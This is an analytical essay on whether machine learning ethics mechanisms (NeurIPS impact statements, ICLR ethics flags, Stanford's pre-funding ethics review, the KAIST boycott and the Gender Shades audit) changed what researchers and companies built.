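Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138, and the shortest was "Not applicable". They read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer to find authors who had effectively declined to write one, and classed 185 as refusals, or 10% of all papers.

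| Main subject of the paper | Declined to write a statement | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

The pattern is partly reassuring, since authors wrote more when their work was closer to practical use. Even among theory papers, three quarters included some statement. But statements in computer vision, the field behind face generators and much surveillance software, averaged only 166 words, compared with 265 for papers on health.

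The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, so a frank statement did not keep it from succeeding. However, OpenAI had announced GPT-3 before the submission deadline, and the statement described a finished model. OpenAI had also been studying the misuse of such models since GPT-2, and might have written much the same analysis without the rule.

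Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to check whether authors gave benefits and harms equal attention. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The averages for "strength" and "limitation" were 1.3 and 0.6. The researchers call this a crude measure. It misses, for example, a benefit that an author implies by saying that a method could be useful in healthcare.

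Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements and grouped passages by topic, which is slower but captures more of the meaning. They took the statements in random order and stopped after 300 because further statements added little. The most common topic was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment came up in 10%. Only 6% mentioned effects on the media, such as misinformation and deepfakes, and only 6% mentioned jobs.

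Efficiency leads the list of social consequences even though it is a technical merit that authors would have advertised anyway. Many did not explain how it would affect anyone outside the field. Still, in 64% of the statements authors said who might be affected by the work, and in 21% they gave some advice on using it, or AI in general, safely or more effectively.

The impact statements varied widely in quality. One paper on polygenic scores, which combine many genetic differences into a single prediction about a person, explained that most of the underlying studies had used people of European ancestry, so the scores are more accurate for them and could widen gaps in health. A doctor or health authority could act on that information. A paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, listed its benefits and then warned that any such method might find military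 uses, adding, "Our work is no exception." The warning is true but applies equally to every other paper on the subject.

### How to comply without an analysis

NeurIPS told researchers submitting theoretical papers that they could satisfy the rule by simply writing, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Nanayakkara and colleagues found papers that did this, some without giving any reason. Another paper's entire statement was that the work was theoretical, had no foreseeable societal consequence and therefore needed no discussion.

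The sentence gives a conclusion without the reasoning. To reach it honestly, an author would have to consider who might use the method, whether it makes some harmful activity cheaper or more accurate, and what happens when it fails. An author who spent a day on these questions could submit the same statement as one who copied the sentence in ten seconds, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the statement which author had considered them.

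The sentence is probably correct for some mathematical papers, but theoretical work may still have consequences. In the sample of 300, 27 statements gave the theoretical nature of the work as a reason to expect no consequences, or no harmful ones. Another 30 called the work theoretical but still named possible effects or said there might be indirect ones. One of these papers said its results could help people design better tools against leaks of private information.

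NeurIPS offered a template for applied papers, with blanks for a positive impact, a negative impact and the results of a failure. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors followed the official suggestions rigidly. Prunkl and colleagues had already noted that very prescriptive guidance leads to boilerplate, while too little guidance leads to poor statements. Survey respondents wanted examples, which could have helped sincere authors but also given the others more to copy.

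The problem extends beyond NeurIPS. The 2025 review *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, by Barnett and colleagues, examined statements from the previous five years at two music technology conferences, ISMIR and NIME, and in other prominent papers on AI music. It concluded that most authors did not use the statements effectively to consider the wider implications of their research. AI music can imitate singers and compete with working musicians, so these authors could not easily claim that their work had no applications.

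### The checklist of 2021

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Its new programme chairs had surveyed authors and consulted other researchers, and reported that authors wanted both more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed responsible research. The chairs introduced a compulsory checklist that covered matters such as whether others could reproduce the results and whether the paper discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Discussing those impacts was only encouraged, and leaving the discussion out was not a reason for rejection.

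The change also meant that writing about harm could take space from the rest of the paper. In 2020 the statement had its own unlimited space. From 2021 any discussion in the main text counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to make up for this, but authors could fill it with more results instead.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 33%. The search could have missed some discussions, but they found none when they read a dozen of the remaining papers. In 2020, 90% of authors had made some attempt at a discussion. Most of them therefore seem to have written one because they were required to, although the page limit may explain part of the drop.

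They then took a random 30% of the passages, 231 in all, and looked at whether authors accepted any responsibility for the harms they described:

| What the 2021 passages contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive impacts, although NeurIPS had asked for negative ones | 84 | 36% |
| Harm from use in the wrong setting or for the wrong task | 41 | 18% |
| Harm from malicious users | 33 | 14% |
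| A proposal for reducing the harm | 26 | 11% |
| A claim that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 8% |
| A measure against the harm that the authors had carried out | 5 | 2% |

Authors often left the problem to somebody else. Some told practitioners to take care but didn't say how. Others wrote that their paper had the same drawbacks as the rest of its subfield and no new ones. That may be true of each paper, but if every author in a subfield says this, nobody deals with the shared problem. Authors often promise more when an ethics reviewer objects.

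The five papers with a measure already in place are the closest these studies come to evidence about what gets built. If the sample is representative, about 0.7% of all papers that year had such a measure. The rule may not have prompted even these. One group noted that training transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, uses a lot of energy, and presented its own faster approximation as the remedy. Researchers routinely work on faster methods for technical reasons, so this group may well have developed the method first and noticed its ethical benefit when writing the impact statement.

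### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without review if they leave it out. Under the current handbook, NeurIPS (2026), authors do not need a section on broader impacts, but they should still consider potential harms and can discuss them anywhere in the paper within the page limit.

NeurIPS drafted a code of ethics in 2022 and published it in 2023. Unlike the 2020 rule on statements, the code prohibits some work outright. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that facilitates illegal activity. It can revoke a paper's publication if the authors have broken the code. In principle this is a much stronger tool than asking for an impact statement, but the ban on weapons research is narrow. Redmon's object detector would have passed, because it was built mainly to recognise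 everyday things and armies adopted it later.

ICML, another of the largest conferences, has adapted the NeurIPS code. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors whose methods, applications or data carry direct risks to make a reasonable effort to identify them, discuss them and explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages authors to propose ways of reducing the risks but does not require it. The author instructions (ICML (2026)) also refer to a separate policy on impact statements. Since 2024 ICML has offered a ready-made statement for authors with nothing unusual to report. They can use it to state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight. Unlike the NeurIPS sentence of 2020, which made a claim that could be wrong, this statement acknowledges consequences without naming any.

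ICLR, the third of these conferences, invites authors to add an ethics statement but leaves the choice to them.

### The case for slow change

Defenders of impact statements do not expect them to stop individual papers. Prunkl and colleagues hope for four other benefits. Researchers, who know their methods well, may foresee uses that outsiders would miss. Policymakers and other researchers can then act early on these warnings. Reading many statements together shows where the field agrees about a risk. Writing them also makes authors reflect, which could in time produce a generation of researchers who are used to such questions and choose their projects accordingly. The organisers of the 2021 ethics review similarly meant it to be "educational, not prohibitive" (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*).

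If this is the goal, a poor first year is a weak objection. Ashurst and colleagues make this point too, since authors had little warning or guidance and one year is too short for good habits to develop. Prunkl and colleagues also wrote that success was "by no means guaranteed" and warned that shallow statements might make ethics look trivial or reassure readers who should be worried.

A bigger weakness is that authors submit the statements with their papers, after they have finished the research. University boards that approve experiments on people, and funders that ask about a project's effects, can intervene before the work starts. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that most authors seemed to have written their statements at the end of their projects. Hecht had advised them to start early, while they could still adapt the project, but NeurIPS had announced the rule only a few months before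 the deadline.

But asking earlier is not enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety. Applicants said they lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields, which hardly any respondents to the NeurIPS survey had done.

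A little evidence suggests that NeurIPS influenced other institutions. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up major ethics reviews of their own and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Reviewers can question a project before anyone builds it, so a conference that prompts such reviews would indirectly change what gets built. But the report comes from the people who ran the NeurIPS process, and they credit the ethics review, not the impact statements. They also don't say whether the new reviews changed any projects.

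A change to the review form weakens a second piece of evidence, the fall in ethics flags at NeurIPS. The share of submissions flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, and the organisers (NeurIPS (2023)) took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2022, however, reviewers could flag a paper in the main track without choosing a type of concern, and they chose none for 80 of the 362 flagged papers. In 2023 they had to choose one. Without those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. The new form does not so easily explain the fall in the separate datasets track, from 25% to 11%, which may be a real improvement.

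The drop in voluntary discussion in 2021 is evidence against the idea that one year of practice would create a habit. Yet 33% could still be far more than before the rule. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, which found that explicit discussion of benefits or harms to society was extremely rare. Nobody has used Liu and colleagues' method to count such passages in NeurIPS papers from before 2020, though it would be fairly easy.

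### Evidence that would test the defence

Prunkl and colleagues asked conferences to collect data on the quality of statements, the influence of authors' employers and researchers' attitudes to the rule. These data would help improve the statements, but they would not show whether anybody chose a different project. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers about their later work and checking whether concerns in one year's statements appear in the research of the following years, which would come closer to showing this.

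If they started from accepted papers, both methods would miss some of the most important cases, such as researchers who began to write a statement, became worried and dropped the project. Also, an author who named a risk in 2020 and worked on it in 2021 might already have been planning that work.

A randomised experiment would deal with the second problem. NeurIPS already runs such experiments on its reviewing process. It could require full statements from a random half of the groups submitting papers and only the checklist from the rest, then compare how often the groups in each half publish weights, add safeguards or restrict the licence. It would have to follow their projects for several years, because the defenders expect slow change. To find out whether statements stop projects from starting, a funder or university would need to run a similar experiment on research proposals and track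 which ones researchers abandon.

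## Whether ethics flags redirect research

An ethics flag should be more likely to change a project than an impact statement that authors write themselves, because the flag comes from a reviewer whose approval they still need. In the most direct test so far, researchers followed 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. In 17% of cases, the later version used different methods or procedures that addressed the concern. But the researchers could not trace another 1,411 flagged papers, so the real effect may be much smaller or much larger.

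### From 47,893 submissions to 446 resubmissions

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and narrowed them down in four steps:

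1. They searched the reviews for a ticked box labelled "Flag for ethics review" and found 2,498 flagged papers. The 2021 records show no flags, so all of these date from 2022 or later.
2. They kept the 1,857 papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn.
3. They searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for later versions. Authors often change a paper's title, so the search also used surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. It produced 6,618 candidates, and they kept the 601 best matches.
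4. They read each of these pairs and confirmed that 446 were the same project.

For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted consent, oversight, data access and release as procedures, and data, models, evaluations and experimental design as methods.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
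| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows total 76 papers, or 17%. In these papers, authors made changes such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent, removing personally identifying information or restricting access to the data. A "mainly rhetorical" change means that authors revised their claims or their discussion of harm but not the technical work.

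Not every flag calls for different research, so the other 83% is not a failure rate. A single reviewer can raise a flag, and the concern may be vague or mistaken. Sometimes a paper needs only a narrower claim or a clearer warning. Nishi and colleagues do not report how many of the 446 concerns were justified.

The second step also removed 641 flagged papers, presumably the ones ICLR accepted. Their authors dealt with reviewers who could still influence the decision, so they may have been more likely to change their papers.

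### Why concessions disappear after rejection

To find out why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They picked these for variety: 11 where the research seemed to have changed, eight where it had not, and six where the authors already followed the practice in question. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concessions out of the later version of the paper.

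The timing of the decision helps explain this. Authors at ICLR reply to reviews while the reviewers can still change their scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that ICLR 2025 accepted 55.7% of papers whose average score rose after these replies, and 7.8% of those whose score stayed the same. Better papers probably gained more from the discussion anyway, but authors clearly have a reason to agree with a reviewer at this stage. Once ICLR has rejected the paper, the reviewer can no longer reward a promise or check whether the authors kept it. The next conference assigns new reviewers, who may not notice the problem.

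In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others, who had not flagged it, gave it a 4 or 5. The ethical concern evidently did not keep that paper out, and it would make sense for authors in this position to focus on the technical objections.

Authors also break promises unrelated to ethics. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a gap between what authors at ICLR 2025 promised in their replies to reviewers and what they then did. Some apparent resistance to ethics may therefore be ordinary neglect of anything that no longer affects the acceptance decision.

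Nishi and colleagues also asked 25 researchers for an interview, and three agreed. One described the resubmitted paper as mostly the same with more metrics, and thought reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip. The third accepted several of the reviewers' points. Their team had cut the part that reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, yet the researcher still called the main criticism a matter of presentation. Three volunteers cannot represent the field, but all of them described reviews as affecting what they published more than what they studied.

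### What the missing papers could hide

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate the effect of flags, because an author who takes a flag very seriously might abandon the project and leave no later version to find. They also have no comparison group of unflagged papers, so they cannot say how many of the 76 changes would have happened anyway, since researchers often add evaluations or clean up their data between submissions.

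The effect of flags is very uncertain because 1,411 of the 1,857 projects were not traced. If none of the untraced projects changed, authors changed only 76 projects, or 4%. If authors abandoned all 1,411 because of the flag, flags redirected or stopped 1,487 projects, or 80%. The effect could also be as low as zero, because flags may not have caused any of the 76 changes.

Neither extreme is likely. The low one requires that not a single flag among the 1,411 led anyone to change or drop a project. The high one ignores how often rejected papers disappear without any flag. Two studies give a rough idea of the normal rate:

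- *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 71.2% of the 24,900 papers ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared. The share of flagged papers that Nishi and colleagues could not trace is only slightly higher, at 76%.
- Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They found 680, so 46% were missing.

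If flagged papers would otherwise have disappeared at one of these rates, only disappearances above that rate could be due to the flag. At the first rate, about 1,322 of the 1,857 papers would have disappeared anyway, which leaves 89 that could be due to the flag. Adding the 76 known changes gives 165.

| Assumption | Projects changed or dropped because of the flag | Share of 1,857 |
|---|---|---|
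| No untraced project changed | 76 | 4% |
| 71% would have disappeared anyway | 165 | 9% |
| 46% would have disappeared anyway | 629 | 34% |
| Authors dropped every untraced project because of the flag | 1,487 | 80% |

The 34% figure is probably too high, because many of the newest papers may still be under review. Of the 2,498 flags, 1,100 date from 2026, and Nishi and colleagues were already interviewing authors that April. Cortes and Lawrence, by contrast, published their results seven years after the conference, which gave authors plenty of time to publish elsewhere.

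The 9% is shaky for a different reason. *Catalyst Papers* also reports that it matched 27,843 of the 36,113 submissions to records in Semantic Scholar, another research catalogue. Since ICLR accepted only 11,213 papers, at least 16,630 of the matches must be rejected papers, which is two thirds of all rejections. That is hard to reconcile with 71% disappearing, unless many of the records are copies of the original ICLR submission. The comparison gives little sign that flagged papers disappear unusually often, so the true share is probably in the lower part of the range. Better data could easily change that estimate.

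The most useful addition would be a comparison group. For each flagged paper, researchers could pick an unflagged paper on a similar topic that ICLR rejected in the same year with similar scores, then search for later versions of both in the same way. People who didn't know which paper had been flagged could check both for the same kind of change, such as better protection of personal data. Repeating the search in two or three years would find slower resubmissions. Researchers could also use a one-question survey to ask the remaining authors whether they had dropped the project, and why.

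ICLR itself could go further, because it knows who wrote each review. Some reviewers presumably flag papers much more readily than others. If chance largely decides which of several suitable reviewers gets a paper, ICLR could compare what later happened to papers that went to frequent flaggers with what happened to similar papers that did not. Peer review does involve a good deal of chance. When NeurIPS had two committees separately review a tenth of its 2014 submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

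### Stanford's review before funding

Conference reviewers see research when it is nearly finished, but Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines projects before they start. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It also has to name principles for reducing these risks and the design decisions that put them into practice. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to list risks and then argue that they were unlikely.
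2. HAI selects the proposals it wants to fund on their merits and sends them to a panel of professors from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. Researchers whose plans are inadequate have to respond, sometimes more than once. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

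In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It required a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, and that a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with diverse groups of students. Both are changes to methods, as Nishi and colleagues use the term. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. After some discussion, the team promised to explain the design's privacy protections in all its papers, a change that Nishi and colleagues would probably have called mainly rhetorical.

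Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and got answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those who had been asked to respond to the panel. Interviews with 16 researchers produced a more modest result:

| Effect on the project | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
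| Too early to name one, but expected an influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| Could have changed, but the data were already collected | 1 |

Two of the four described major changes, and one of these had made privacy its central research question. The last row shows that even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

A quarter of these interviewees named a concrete change, compared with 17% of the resubmissions to ICLR. The figures measure different things, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents, while Bernstein and colleagues relied on what researchers said about their own plans. Nobody had measured the interviewees' attitudes to ethics before the review, and a few had applied for the grant because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues had also designed the review they were evaluating, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

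Bernstein and colleagues also did not check whether researchers kept their promises in the finished work. Stanford's panel loses much of its leverage once HAI pays out the money, just as ICLR's reviewers lose much of theirs after a paper is rejected. The organisers planned to examine the commitments again in researchers' annual grant reports. If they did, comparing those reports with the original proposals would provide much better evidence than the survey.

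The review has continued. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for $67 million in research funds. Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that others could use its program to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor the actual ones, but the panel asked it to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for help. This led the panel to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

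Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which offers up to $75,000 per proposal, still requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The condition applies only to money from participating programmes, so researchers who dislike it can seek funding elsewhere.

### A longer record in computer security

Computer security conferences began asking authors about ethics in 2013, seven years before NeurIPS required impact statements. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) is based on 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviews with 20 researchers, half of them senior. Three of the four conferences now have ethics committees. The committees examine flagged papers, question their authors and advise the conference chairs, who can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Interviewees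 traced the committees partly to a scandal in 2021, when one of the conferences accepted a paper whose authors had secretly submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system.

Ethical terms were largely absent from papers at these conferences well into the late 2000s, but appeared in 22.3% of them in 2024. This increase is weak evidence that the research itself changed, as Nishi and colleagues' rhetorical revisions show. One senior interviewee did say that researchers could no longer carry out some of the questionable studies that were possible 15 years ago. Defenders of ethics rules hope for this kind of slow change, but the interviewee's account is only one person's impression.

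Although the committees have more experience, they still judge studies only after they are finished. Interviewees pointed out that authors can often repair some faults during review, such as failing to warn a company about a flaw in its software, but cannot undo the mistreatment of participants. Similarly, a machine learning team can still withhold a model after a reviewer objects, but it is too late to ask for consent before collecting the data.

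Some junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee earlier. Two senior interviewees said that such a service had existed but closed because few people used it. One reason for the low use was that the authors who most need advice may not realise that their work raises ethical questions. Stanford avoids this problem by making its review compulsory for applicants.

Requiring researchers to write about ethics also has drawbacks. In 2025 the USENIX Security conference required an ethics section in every paper and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly for leaving it out. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect, but two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

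One interviewee had seen a leading security conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Nishi and colleagues want to prevent this in machine learning by requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Authors would say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern, and an independent ethics reviewer would assess their response. The ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier review.

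Many authors already worry that a past rejection will prejudice new reviewers. In a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish rejected papers, and more than half of those who explained why mentioned this risk. Keeping the disclosure confidential would reduce that risk, but a mistaken flag could still take up an author's time at every new conference. Authors might also hide their flags. A new conference could check papers from ICLR against the public reviews, but to check papers from NeurIPS and ICML, it would need those conferences to share confidential records.

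## Boycotts, audits and withdrawn datasets

Conference reviewers lose most of their influence over a project once they reject the paper, but outsiders have put pressure on universities and companies in other ways. In April 2018, a South Korean university responded to a boycott within hours by making a public pledge. An audit of facial analysis software published that year preceded large improvements in the products it named. In 2019, complaints about face datasets led their creators to take them offline. The audit is fairly good evidence that outside criticism changed a product, but it is much less clear that the pledge or the withdrawn datasets changed what people built.

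### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's top universities, opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Fortune (2018) cited local reports that the centre would create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about its plans in early March. He did not get the assurances he wanted, so he organised a boycott.

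*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the letter, which Walsh released on 4 April. Its 56 signers came from 30 countries and included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", meaning weapons that find and attack targets without adequate human supervision. They objected to Hanwha's record, which included cluster munitions and a sentry robot, but did not ask KAIST to end the partnership or close the centre.

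KAIST responded within hours, according to NDTV. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing killer robots and promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on the weapons the letter described. The signers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after the letter came out.

The boycott almost certainly caused the pledge. Walsh had been asking for about a month, but KAIST made its public promise only when the boycott began. A United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, due to start in Geneva the following week, probably drew more press attention to the letter. But Shin was clearly answering the boycott, since he also wrote to the signers himself. KAIST had reason to worry about isolation. Times Higher Education ranked it 95th in the world (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018), and a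 university competing at that level needs foreign partners.

There is much less evidence that the pledge changed the centre's work. The Korea Times (2018) listed the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a system for training pilots and a technique for tracking objects. KAIST could argue that none of these was a weapon without human control. Walsh did not want to stop all military research, and thought robots were ideal for clearing minefields. IFLScience reported that he considered KAIST's answer a success but still doubted that anyone could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine on an underwater mission.

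The boycott stopped nothing if Shin was right that KAIST had never planned such weapons. If the press reports were accurate, the pledge may have narrowed the research, but the signers had no way to check because they had asked for assurances, not inspections or regular reports. The letter also did not define meaningful human control. It is unclear what the centre built after April 2018. Someone could compare its later contracts and publications with the four original tasks, though military secrecy might hide the most important records.

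### Gender Shades

Walsh's letter concerned weapons that KAIST might build, while Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software that companies were already selling. They examined gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Gender classification differs from facial recognition, which police use to look for suspects by checking whether faces belong to the same person.

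Earlier test collections contained so few darker-skinned women that a classifier could fail on many of them and still get a good overall score. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one US government collection. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women and countries whose people differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin. The researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker" and determined gender from names, titles and photographs.

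They ran the test in April and May 2017. No classifier mislabelled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

The European portraits tended to be sharper, which could have explained part of this gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits and members of many skin colours. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, so poor photographs were not the main reason for the gap.

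The researchers sent the companies a version of their paper without company names on 19 December 2017, and published it with the names in February 2018. This gave the companies a short time to respond before publication, as security researchers often do when they report a software flaw. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

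### Named and unnamed companies

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. They added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

| Faces with the wrong gender label | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
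| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named in 2018) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named in 2018) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

The collection contained about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled about 56 of them in 2017 and four in 2018, while Amazon's mislabelled about 85.

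In 2018 Amazon's software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women almost as often as IBM's and Face++'s had 15 months earlier, and Kairos's did so slightly more often than Microsoft's had. If general progress in the field had caused the improvements at IBM, Microsoft and Face++, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is more direct evidence of its influence.

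The comparison has a serious gap, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If their error rates had been twice as high then, they would have improved about as much as IBM without having been audited. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because police used its software and Kairos because it had publicly responded to Gender Shades. Kairos's software still mislabelled more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women, even though the company had already taken an interest in the problem.

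IBM may have had another reason to improve. When Gender Shades came out, IBM told the researchers that it had been working on accuracy for the past nine months, Quartz reported. That work would have started around May 2017, about seven months before IBM received the paper. IBM was the first to release a new version but cut its error rate on darker-skinned women the least, so it may have released an update that was already under way. There is better evidence that the audit influenced Microsoft, which took longer, improved far more and described changes to its training data and testing.

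IBM ran its own version of the test and reported that its software had an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, but it counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every label and found an error rate of 17.0%.

A company could also have improved on these portraits without doing as well on other faces. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared the collection, but their paper explained how to rebuild it from public websites. Testing on a second, secret set of faces would have shown whether the improvement was general.

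Gender Shades probably sped up the repairs, especially at Microsoft. Conditions were favourable, because the paper exposed a measurable fault that the companies could correct within months, and correcting it improved the product for customers without requiring the companies to give up sales.

### What better accuracy leaves unsolved

Accuracy matters a great deal to people who fear that police will arrest the wrong person, but it does not help those who fear that police will identify everyone at a demonstration, since a more accurate system would do that better. The gains in gender classification did not resolve even the fear of wrongful arrest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. The rate of false matches was often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American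 faces than for white ones.

Improving accuracy can also create new problems. A request to treat groups equally led IBM to collect more faces so that its software would work on more kinds of people. It built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the website Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but the people in them had not agreed to help train facial recognition.

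In a later version of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini warned that facial analysis could still threaten privacy and civil liberties even as the differences in accuracy shrank. Addressing those threats requires restrictions on who can buy the software and how they can use it.

### The withdrawals of June 2020

On 8 June 2020 IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest move yet by a large technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Two days later Amazon announced that it would stop police from using its facial recognition for a year. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

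The protests over the killing of George Floyd best explain the companies' timing. Raji and Buolamwini's results had been public since January 2019, when VentureBeat reported that Amazon's service had mistaken 31% of darker-skinned women for men. Amazon kept offering its software to police for another 17 months. Floyd died on 25 May 2020, and all three companies acted within 17 days. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor in his letter.

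The companies also had reason to expect new laws. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already restricted the technology, and several federal bills were in preparation. In its letter to Congress, IBM (2020) welcomed a police reform bill that the recipients had just introduced. A company that expects restrictions gives up less by withdrawing early, and may gain more influence over the law. IBM gave up even less because the business reportedly brought in little revenue.

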